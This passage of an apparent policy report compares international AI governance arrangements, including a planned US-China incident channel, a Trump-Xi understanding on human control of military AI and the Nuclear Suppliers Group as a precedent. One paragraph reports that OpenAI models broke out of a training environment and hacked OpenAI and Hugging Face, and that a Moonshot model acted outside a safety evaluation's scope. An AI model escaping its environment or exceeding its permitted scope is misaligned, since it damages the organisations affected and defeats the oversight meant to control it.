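- **Who answers.** The published passages name no office on either side. Bessent negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry does not normally run a country's cyber defences.
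- **How fast.** They set no deadline for a warning or a reply.
- **What a warning contains.** Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what notifications each side would give. Telling a rival that "one of our models is behaving unexpectedly" reveals much less than naming the model and the method it used.

It is also unclear whether the channel would cover warnings about discoveries, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. These were not accidents, but they could have serious consequences for China.

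Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. That line connected two governments that owned the weapons they were worried about, whereas private companies build most AI. David Edelman, who takes part in unofficial US-China talks on AI for Brookings, points out that no state has a monopoly on the technology. So before Washington can warn Beijing, a company has to notice the problem and tell Washington. If that takes a week, a line that works in minutes will not help much.

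The channel was probably not operating by early December 2026. Bessent still spoke of it as a plan on 10 November, and neither government has publicly announced its opening since. The governments could have exchanged contact details quietly, but a warning line that other officials and companies do not know about would be hard to use.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration and three days after Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

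Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least some minimal guardrails on AI would be good but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. It isn't clear whether the presidents' conversation was the "exchange" that both governments had scheduled for November or whether officials also met separately.

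Bessent announced something more specific the next day, in an interview with CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the interview, and he described the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing:

1. Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
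2. AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
3. Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, since firing is a military decision. The third would not cover it, because a commander could order the operation and leave thousands of later targeting decisions to software. For years, much of the argument between governments in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons has been about this difference.

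Voice of America reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which does not single out military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

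| Commitment | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | In both governments' published accounts |
| Regular dialogue on AI | September 2026 | In two separate texts that nearly match |
| Incident channel | September 2026 | In the same two texts |
| Exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | Bessent's speech, as something he expects |
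| Minimal guardrails | November 2026 | Trump's interview, undefined |
| Humans in military decisions | November 2026 | Bessent's interview, in three versions |

Apart from the nuclear commitment, the two governments' written commitments are about talking. The commitments about what their armed forces or companies may do exist mostly in American officials' spoken accounts, so the two sides have no common text to settle a disagreement about the military understanding. Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that rivals sometimes write down informal understandings when they become unsure who will lead the other side, so the military understanding may also be written down eventually.

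### Why it might work without trust

Edelman and Hass have taken part for seven years in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua on AI and national security. It is a Track II dialogue, a meeting between experts and former officials. Edelman says it rests on mutual interest, since the US and Chinese governments do not trust each other on these matters. He compares it to the Cold War, when American and Soviet officials discussed their security interests while remaining enemies.

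A warning line suits that approach because the sender benefits too. In the example of the electricity company, Washington would want Beijing to know that the intrusion was an accident, because otherwise China might retaliate. Since a government usually has its own reason to report an accident, the arrangement does not depend much on the threat of punishment, unlike the tariff cuts in Downs and colleagues' example.

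The channel also avoids the security risk that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, because each government decides what to reveal.

Comparing test methods reveals more, but Singer thinks the two governments should start there anyway, because AI testing is immature in both countries and a shared baseline would help both. He wants them to discuss, for example, how to organise red teams, the groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would exclude the techniques each side uses to make models give up sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. American companies would advise their government on what to exclude.

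The two countries have more to compare than they did in 2024. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. China is not a member of the safety institutes' network, so the dialogue could be the only official setting where American and Chinese testers can explain any differences in their scores. Both countries also worry about terrorists or criminals using AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and neither loses when the other prevents this.

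### Why it might not

Nobody can check the warnings, which keeps exposure low but also makes them hard to believe. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident, or say nothing about a real accident because it was embarrassing, and the other side could not distinguish that silence from having nothing to report. A government that suspects this may ignore true warnings. Using the channel for small incidents first would probably make it somewhat more credible, but that requires a low reporting threshold, which the two sides have not agreed on.

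The dialogue's link to trade is another weakness. Bessent and He, who lead the trade negotiations, also handled AI in the same round of talks. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months and left tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions to later negotiations (ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). The next decision on the truce will probably come when the presidents meet in Miami in mid-December. If the trade talks broke down, either side could suspend the AI dialogue to apply pressure.

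So far the evidence is mildly reassuring. The United States tightened chip controls three days before Shenzhen, and the presidents discussed AI anyway. The trade talks have also given AI discussions a regular schedule and senior negotiators, which the Geneva talks did not have. But neither government has yet had to give up anything important under the AI agreement, which makes it easy to keep talking.

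The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the two leaders' relationship now defines relations between their countries. They met three times in 2026 and made a little progress on AI at each meeting. The Geneva dialogue shows how little may survive a change of president: Trump took office eight months after it, and sixteen more months passed before he and Xi agreed to start again. Monthly contact between staff would be harder to stop than a summit, but neither government has announced any.

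The US-China channel excludes all other countries. Cai wants any cooperation between the two to remain open to developing countries. That concern is reasonable for a warning line, because an accident involving an American or Chinese AI model could cause damage in a third country that neither government has promised to warn.

### Chips for safety

The Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted relief from export controls, and the Americans wanted to discuss safety. In an obvious deal, known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and in return China would commit to stronger safety measures.

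Singer argues that the United States should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He does not explain his reasons at length, but his case for a narrow dialogue implies one. If both governments already have an interest in preventing the worst misuse, Washington should not have to offer Beijing concessions to do it. Concessions could even teach China to hold back on safety until the next offer.

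The two halves of the bargain are also hard to match, because the United States cannot take chips back once a Chinese company has them, while a safety commitment can lapse at any time. Checking that commitment would mean inspecting how Chinese companies train and test their models, the sort of inspection that Coe and Vaynman expect states to resist. The current administration also sees its technological lead as protection. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, and he believes the lead is why China is talking at all.

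The best argument for offering China more than an incident channel comes from Gilligan's model, in which total pollution falls further when the other states bring in the biggest polluter with an offer it can accept. China has little reason to accept real constraints on its companies if it gets only a channel in return. But the states in Gilligan's model can measure pollution, and there is no comparable measure of how safely a company trains an AI model.

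The offer may have lost value because Washington already lets approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that orders were few because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips. He has an interest in playing down China's need for American chips, but if he is right, only the chips Washington is least willing to sell would give it much leverage in a negotiation.

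China is also developing export controls that it could trade in negotiations. Two of its ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, and EconoTimes reports that they cited the risk of AI escaping control or spreading improperly. Bessent had given a similar reason for the talks in May, saying they would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

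## Nuclear export controls: a small group that included the rival

In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began meeting in London with five other governments to agree on rules for nuclear exports. That group, now the Nuclear Suppliers Group, was as small as many of the AI groups but included both rivals from the start. It supplemented a much broader agreement, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

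### The treaty and its gaps

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), whose text is published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides states into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They may not help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, every member keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for it. The members also commit to negotiating on disarmament, and any state may join.

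The treaty barred its members from selling nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material came under safeguards. But the rule did not mention technology, meaning designs and know-how. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and could sell on easier terms. A committee of exporters led by the Swiss academic Claude Zangger drew up a list of goods that should trigger safeguards, but the list also left out technology, and France did not take part.

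In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. An American firm had also influenced the design of the plant that extracted the plutonium, according to Gheorghe (2019) in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. The reactor had no international safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed, as Stewart (2025) explains in *Finally a functional regime*, a study of British archives.

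### Secret meetings in London

The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, chose a quiet meeting of the main exporters over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. American officials wondered how Moscow would feel about being the only communist participant, and considered assuring it that its allies could join later. By December 1974 the Soviet Union had agreed to attend.

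France, an American ally, was harder to persuade. French officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves and being isolated in it. West Germany would not take part without France. Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. The seven governments met in London on 25 April 1975 and agreed on guidelines that November. They added eight more members over the next two years, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

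In January 1978 all 15 governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them the next month as *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). The suppliers wanted to take safeguards out of "the field of commercial competition", so that no exporter could win a contract by asking fewer questions. The main rules for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states were:

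- The buyer's government must promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive.
- Goods on a shared trigger list must come under IAEA safeguards. So must enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants that the buyer builds with the supplier's technology.
- Suppliers should show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce the material for a bomb.
- A buyer may not use a supplied enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent.
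- The buyer may resell the goods only to a country that makes the same promises.

Each government told the IAEA separately that it would follow the guidelines, which were not a treaty. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they did not yet have the laws to apply the technology rules in full.

The suppliers failed to agree on full-scope safeguards, which would have required a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, not only those using imported goods. The Soviet Union and Britain jointly proposed this stricter rule in 1977, and most delegations agreed but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), an archive's summary of a British Foreign Office file. West Germany was also opposed. When the IAEA published the guidelines, it included a Soviet declaration calling full control a "necessary condition" for effective safeguards. This case differs from the theory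 of Downs and colleagues because leaving out the rival would not have deepened the agreement. The rival favored stricter rules, and the most reluctant state was an ally.

### Why the two rivals could belong to the same group

Neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the superpowers colluded because they had seen how the spread of weapons disrupted their own alliances. It adds that working together let them share the burden of pressing other states to comply, and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. In *Article Review Forum 68* (introduced by Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks this argument neglects the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing balance between the two arsenals, which pushed both sides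 to stabilise Europe.

Each superpower could also have undermined the other's restraint by selling what the other withheld. In 1955, while the United States was arranging a research reactor for India, the head of India's atomic programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. India then invited the Soviet leaders, who offered nuclear cooperation, and Indian officials told the Americans about the benefits Moscow could provide. Gheorghe concludes that India got better technology, financing and terms this way. Common rules make such bargaining harder, but only if every major seller follows them.

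The rules also revealed almost nothing about the superpowers' own weapons, because they applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. Exposure in the joining inequality was therefore close to zero for both. In the 1950s, by contrast, the Soviet Union had refused to open its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, fearing that Western powers would use what the inspectors learned. One of Britain's aims in the talks was to keep the guidelines from affecting its own status as a nuclear-weapon state. The rules also put few constraints on Moscow, since it exported little nuclear technology at the time and was already careful about what it sold.

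Having a rival in the group still had some drawbacks. The United States hesitated to invite Brazil, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to learn about U.S. talks with Brazil. In 1978, when Britain wanted to stop Pakistan from buying parts for uranium enrichment, it approached other exporting countries one by one, partly because British officials worried Moscow might exploit the matter and draw Pakistan closer.

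### CoCom, a group aimed at the rival

Several of the same Western governments also belonged to the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet Union and its allies and let each member veto another's sale. Soviet membership would have defeated CoCom's purpose. French officials told the British in 1975 that they did not want the nuclear group to become another CoCom.

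| | NPT | Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1978 | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that joins | 15 exporting countries | Western allies |
| Soviet Union | Member | Member | Target |
| Exports controlled | Nuclear goods for non-nuclear-weapon states | Nuclear goods and technology for non-nuclear-weapon states | Sensitive goods for the Soviet bloc |
| Force | Binding treaty | Voluntary guidelines | Joint control, with a veto for each member |

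Pax Silica, which excludes China, is more like CoCom than like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, though its members cannot veto one another's exports.

CoCom disbanded in 1994, after the end of the Cold War. A few years earlier, its members had taken some nuclear-related goods off its list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then drew up its own controls on goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Some control over nuclear-related exports had therefore moved from a group that targeted Moscow to one that included it.

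### A long pause, and then growth

The suppliers held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991. France feared that another meeting would anger developing countries, which suspected the suppliers of ganging up on them. The Carter administration, which had concentrated on stopping reprocessing, moved that debate into a separate international study. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep meeting, so again superpower rivalry did not stop the meetings.

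The pause mattered because Pakistan was then buying parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. As early as 1976, Britain had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices found in many industrial machines, for this purpose. The guidelines did not cover ordinary goods like these. Britain began controlling exports of inverters in 1978 and then asked other countries to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Stewart thinks that if the group had kept meeting, it would probably have been the main place to coordinate controls on such goods. That is plausible, but the members might not have agreed in time.

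Governments revived the group after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced. In 1992 the members adopted full-scope safeguards and a control list for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. France joined the NPT the same year, which removed its main objection to full-scope safeguards.

China joined the group in 2004. The group now has 48 members, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by NTI, an American foundation that works on nuclear risks. In 2008 it made its best-known exception, which let members sell civilian nuclear goods to India. India had tested weapons, had never joined the NPT and kept part of its programme outside safeguards. One of its tests had led to the group's creation. The National Security Archive writes that the exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime".

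### Complaints from outside

Countries outside the group could object that it undercut the NPT's bargain. They had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology, and then a few exporters met in secret to decide which technology they could have. American officials agreed to publish the guidelines partly to answer fears of a "secret cartel". The criticism continued after publication. In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee instead of the suppliers' group, partly because the committee drew its authority from the NPT and was less open to the charge of being a club of nuclear haves.

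The Soviet Union, a member of the group, made a similar complaint. In 1991 its representative in Vienna argued that the group should not reconvene without major customers such as India. The representative also implied that Britain was behind the decision not to invite emerging suppliers, according to *Pages 33-35 from FCO 177-95* (2023), a summary of another British file. Moscow later told Britain that it regretted their absence but welcomed the meeting.

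The 2008 exception strengthened the outsiders' case. It exempted India, which had refused to join the NPT, while outsiders that had joined and accepted inspections everywhere still had no vote on the export rules. In the 1970s the members had considered admitting customer countries, including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. But because any change needed unanimous consent, membership would have let each of those customers block tighter limits on its own purchases.

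### Did the group slow the spread of weapons?

Gheorghe finds that nuclear weapons spread more slowly after suppliers began to cooperate. She traced who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, and compared periods between 1945 and 2014. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons in that time, seven did so by 1974, when exporters competed with few limits, and two between 1975 and 1990. After that, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply once suppliers cooperated. She then used archives to trace how India, South Korea and Romania tried to buy technology.

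The timing fits her argument, but ten cases are too few to separate the group's effect from that of other changes. The NPT entered into force in 1970, and the United States also used sanctions and promises of protection to discourage more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The group held no full meetings during most of the period in which she credits it with strong regulation. Her trade figures count whole facilities but not parts, so they leave out the purchases Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme.

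Coe and Vaynman studied the NPT and its enforcement more broadly. They used data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty, and concluded that the whole system substantially reduced the spread of weapons. The result supports cooperation between the rivals, but it does not show how much export rules added.

Kemp (2014), the main sceptic, examines the history of the gas centrifuge in twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* and argues that nearly any state could build a basic version without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). If Kemp is right, most states without nuclear weapons lack them by choice.

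The findings are compatible. Supplier cooperation made it much harder to buy a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant, which was the quickest route to a bomb for a country with little expertise. It did less to stop a determined government from buying parts or developing its own centrifuges. Delaying such a government could still matter, because it gives the government time to change its mind and allies time to press it.

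### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear suppliers mostly controlled things they could weigh and count. The 1978 rules applied to a country's purchases of natural uranium above 500 kilograms a year. They covered technology only as technical data "in physical form", and exempted published data. A trained AI model is a file that people can copy, and once a company has published it, nobody can take it back. Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities to another model without anyone copying the file. Export controls suit advanced chips better, since few companies can make them, but the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

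Private companies also have a larger role in AI. Nuclear exporters were often companies too, but they needed their government's approval to sell abroad, so Gheorghe can treat each country as a single supplier. Governments had built the bombs and knew which exports were dangerous, whereas AI companies develop the most capable models and often discover the dangers first. Many of these companies publish models that anyone can download, so an agreement between supplier governments would not work unless those governments first controlled what their own companies release.

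Rivalry between the members may be the hardest difference to overcome. By 1975 both superpowers had large arsenals, and the export rules did not limit them. The United States and China are still competing to develop AI, and each is offering it to other countries to win partners. Washington also restricts Chinese companies' access to the chips they need for their best models. CoCom had restricted exports to the Soviet Union too, but Moscow could build its own reactors and enrichment plants. An AI suppliers' group would ask China to help enforce controls on goods that China itself struggles to buy. Gheorghe expects supplier cooperation to weaken as rivalry between great powers grows. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that rivalry is already weakening nuclear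 cooperation.

Export rules would also do nothing about an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory. The two countries' shared worry about terrorists and criminals is the closest match to the London group's concern in 1975. But that group dealt with governments that had to order a reactor from a known supplier and could promise something in return, whereas a criminal group can download a model without anyone's permission.

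## What decided who was in and who was out

No single explanation accounts for who joined these agreements and who stayed out. The change of government in Washington best explains the American refusals. Each agreement's purpose explains why China is outside Pax Silica and why the Soviet Union could belong to the nuclear suppliers' group. In some cases where China is absent, public records do not show whether it was invited.

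The table breaks the eight cases into 17 texts and groups, because states often joined one but not another. The rivals are the United States and China, except in the nuclear case, where they are the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Agreement | Convenor | Rivals invited | Rivals that joined | What it required | What members revealed | Was a rival the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Britain | Both | Both | Very little | Nothing sensitive | No |
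| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | Britain | US; China probably not | US | Voluntary tests of new models | Results, where members chose to share them | No |
| Secure AI guidelines, 2023 | Britain, US | No record for China | US | Voluntary advice | Nothing sensitive | Partly |
| Seoul leaders' texts, 2024 | South Korea, Britain | US | US | Support for a network of institutes | Nothing sensitive | No |
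| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | South Korea, Britain | Both | US | Plans to define severe risks | Nothing sensitive | No |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | US | No record for China | US | Joint work, no fixed duties | Code and logs from joint tests | Not at the start |
| Military AI: The Hague, 2023 | Netherlands | Both | Both | Very little | Nothing sensitive | No |
| Military AI: American declaration, 2023 | US | Any interested state | US | Little | Nothing sensitive | No |
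| Military AI: Seoul, 2024 | South Korea | Both | US | Little, but with a nuclear clause | Nothing sensitive | No |
| Military AI: A Coruña, 2026 | Spain | Both | Neither | Little, but firmer on testing | Nothing sensitive | No |
| Paris summit, 2025 | France | Both | China | Very little | Nothing sensitive | No |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | India | Both | Both | Almost nothing | Nothing sensitive | No |
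| UN panel and dialogue, 2025–2026 | UN General Assembly | All members | China backed the panel; the US opposed it but attended the dialogue | No duties | Nothing sensitive | No |
| Pax Silica, 2025 | US | US | US | Cooperation on supply chains | Little so far | Yes, dependence on China |
| WAICO, 2026 | China | Open proposal; invitations unknown | China | No work programme yet | Nothing so far | No |
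| US-China dialogue, 2026 | US, China | Both | Both | Talks and a planned warning line | Whatever each chooses | Partly, through accidents |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | US | Both | Both | Conditions on exports | Little about their own weapons | No |

How broad and demanding an agreement was only partly explains whether it included rivals. Rivals joined the broad, weak agreements at Bletchley and New Delhi, while allies kept the testing plan, the network of institutes and Pax Silica to themselves. But the United States refused the broad Paris text, and both powers refused the one from A Coruña. The smallest group in the table consists of the two rivals alone, and the most demanding text is the nuclear one, which the Soviet Union accepted. The narrow allied agreements were not especially demanding. The cyber guidelines, for example, are free advice that anyone can read.

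### China's nine absences

China is missing from nine of the 17. It declined some, and the organisers of others never asked it.

| | Clear | Probable |
|---|---|---|
| China declined | Military AI texts from Seoul and A Coruña | Seoul ministerial statement; American declaration on military AI |
| Nobody invited China | Seoul leaders' texts; Pax Silica | Bletchley testing plan |

That makes four refusals and three exclusions. Public records are not enough to classify the other two, the cyber guidelines and the network of safety institutes. Only two of the refusals and two of the exclusions are clear, which leaves five of the nine cases open to some doubt.

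The best-documented refusal is China's decision not to back the text of the 2024 military summit in Seoul. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation", according to Fox News, but did not explain the decision.

The network of institutes is the hardest case. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, gives three possible explanations for China's absence that observers were discussing in private. Chinese officials may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The last explanation is hard to class as either refusal or exclusion, because China would have stayed out for fear of being rejected.

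Exclusion from one meeting can also lead to refusal at the next, as may have happened in Seoul in May 2024. Velasco and colleagues warned that China might similarly feel excluded if the summits relied too heavily on the network of institutes.

Published accounts sometimes fail to distinguish between declining to sign an agreement and not being invited to. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, China "refrained from signing" the Seoul Declaration. But that declaration came from the leaders' meeting, and CSIS reports that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

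By contrast, no record shows a convenor excluding the United States from any of the 17 groups. It attended in Paris and A Coruña but refused to endorse either text, and it voted against the UN panel. The reason for its absence from WAICO is unclear because nobody has published the invitations. The lack of a recorded exclusion is weak evidence that Beijing is more open than Washington, because China convened only one of the groups by itself, while the United States or its allies convened most of the others.

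### Cost of commitments

China's choices on military AI fit this explanation best. It endorsed the modest 2023 text but declined the firmer one a year later. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said the first summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. India and Israel also attended the Seoul summit without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Israel had not signed the weaker text either, so the firmer wording cannot explain why it didn't sign in Seoul.

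China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement also fits, since that text went a little further than the Bletchley Declaration. The American refusals don't fit, because the Paris text required very little and the A Coruña text was looser on human control than the Seoul text that the United States had endorsed.

The nuclear guidelines, which required the most, also fit this explanation poorly, though better than they seem to, because they required little of the Soviet Union. The explanation depends on the burden on a particular state, and an agreement can require a lot of its members in general but little of the rival.

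### Information exposure

No agreement in the table that includes both rivals requires either one to reveal something it wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control would predict this.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because almost none of the agreements in the table expose much about their members. The testing plan could have done so if its members had shared results for unreleased models. The institutes' published joint tests have so far revealed little that would help a rival. No rival has been invited to join a highly revealing agreement, so the explanation has not really been tested.

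Exposure may still shape officials' expectations. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers are sceptical of technical cooperation with China partly because it could inadvertently improve capabilities with military uses. That would be a reason to keep China out of the network even before the network's work becomes sensitive. But this concern cannot explain who was left out of the cyber guidelines, which are public, or any of the refusals to sign declarations, since signing reveals nothing.

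### The rival as the target

Shared purpose explains membership most clearly in Pax Silica, which excludes China because its members are trying to depend less on it. The nuclear suppliers included the Soviet Union because it shared their worry about other countries acquiring nuclear weapons.

The cyber guidelines fit in part, because Chinese hackers are among the attackers that worry the agencies behind them.

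The US-China channel shows that a rival can be a source of the danger and still belong in the group. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, later acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Each government therefore had reason to fear accidents in the other country, and its own companies might cause the next one. A country can buy minerals from another supplier, but only the rival government can call to explain what its companies' models are doing.

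This explanation doesn't fit the Bletchley testing plan or the network of institutes, neither of which was directed at China when it began. It also does little to explain refusals, because neither power refused a text that was openly aimed at it.

### Dislike of the convenor or the forum

The American vote against the UN panel is the strongest evidence here, because the United States objected to the UN having any role. China's absence from the American declaration on military AI may be another example. When asked about the Seoul military summit, Mao pointed to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which suggests that China prefers its own text to someone else's.

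Beijing prefers the UN, but it has also signed at Bletchley, The Hague and Paris, all outside the UN system. Singer and colleagues show that under the document presented in Paris by CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes, the UN would be the central platform, but safety institutes around the world would also have an active part. China's delegation in Paris was more senior than the one at Bletchley, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. So its refusals in Seoul the year before were not the start of a general withdrawal from the summits.

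Some states changed their answers from one meeting of a forum to the next, which a settled dislike of the forum cannot explain. China endorsed the first military AI text and refused the next two, while the United States endorsed the first two and refused the third. In one series of summits, the United States also signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and endorsed in New Delhi.

The host might matter more than the series. Since 2025, amid strained relations with Europe, the United States has refused two texts with European hosts and endorsed one with an Indian host. But the Indian text also left out most of what the United States disliked about the French one, so the effect of the host can't be separated from that of the wording. The United States has also stayed in the network of institutes under British coordination, which would be odd if it objected to European leadership as such.

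### A change of government

All the American refusals in the table came after January 2025. President Trump withdrew his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office, according to Singer and colleagues, so the shift was quick and deliberate. The change of president explains more of the American choices than any other factor.

It does not predict all of them, since the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text, kept its seat in the network and agreed to a dialogue with China that the previous administration had failed to sustain. A more precise account is that the administration avoids texts that give international bodies a role in governing AI, and accepts voluntary texts and direct deals. That account fits the UN panel, Paris, New Delhi and the dialogue with China. It does not fit A Coruña well, because the text there was voluntary and set up no new body.

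Nor did American refusals begin with Trump, since the Biden administration had not adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics by March 2024.

A change of leader does not explain why China's answer on military AI changed, because Xi was in power throughout. Domestic politics may have played a part, but there is no public sign of it.

### Why states join

The five explanations mostly cover reasons to stay out. Smaller states often have something to gain from joining, and what they gain may depend on who convenes the agreement. In the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that many signatories of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to the strongest American models. The US government had recently delayed the release of one such model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These signatories may care less about Pax Silica's text than about staying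 on good terms with a supplier.

Some countries are absent for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian member of the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020, mostly by advanced economies. In *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia*, Keith (2024) suggests that a restrictive membership process and a shortage of translations may have kept others away. Both problems would be easy to fix.

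### What research on forum choice has found

Few researchers have tested why states choose particular AI forums, and their methods differ widely.

In the blog post *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, the researcher Surasky (2025) scored all 193 UN members on their part in two General Assembly resolutions on AI, one civilian and one military. A state got the most credit for presenting a draft, less for co-sponsoring it and less again for adding its name at adoption. He then trained models to separate active states from the rest. A decision tree, which sorts states through a series of yes-or-no splits, was right 77.6 percent of the time. The most useful predictors were digital infrastructure, democracy, the rule of law and readiness for AI. Trade ties with the United States, China and the EU alone gave 62 percent accuracy. Membership of blocs such as the G20 or BRICS added little.

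Surasky concludes that a state's capacity at home matters more than its alignment. The post does not give the size of the two groups, so it is hard to know how much better the models did than always guessing the larger one. It also measures sponsorship at the UN, where nobody can exclude a member. Capacity may explain which states have diplomats with the time and expertise to negotiate on AI, but not why the United States led one of those resolutions in 2024 and voted against the UN panel in 2026, since its digital infrastructure remained strong throughout.

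Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied membership rules in a draft paper, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They coded 15 AI agreements and institutions from public documents. They scored how open each one's membership was, from 0 to 1, and scored its priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety.

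| | Openness of membership | Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| UN dialogue and panel | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Bletchley | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| Network of safety institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 0.30 | −1.5 |

They found that bodies that select members by shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state lean towards sovereignty and development. On this view, China is outside the network because members see it as a club for states with common values, not because of what it does. The Bletchley Declaration complicates this, because it had the same score for priorities as the network and China signed it, so an agreement can evidently prioritise safety without selecting members by their values.

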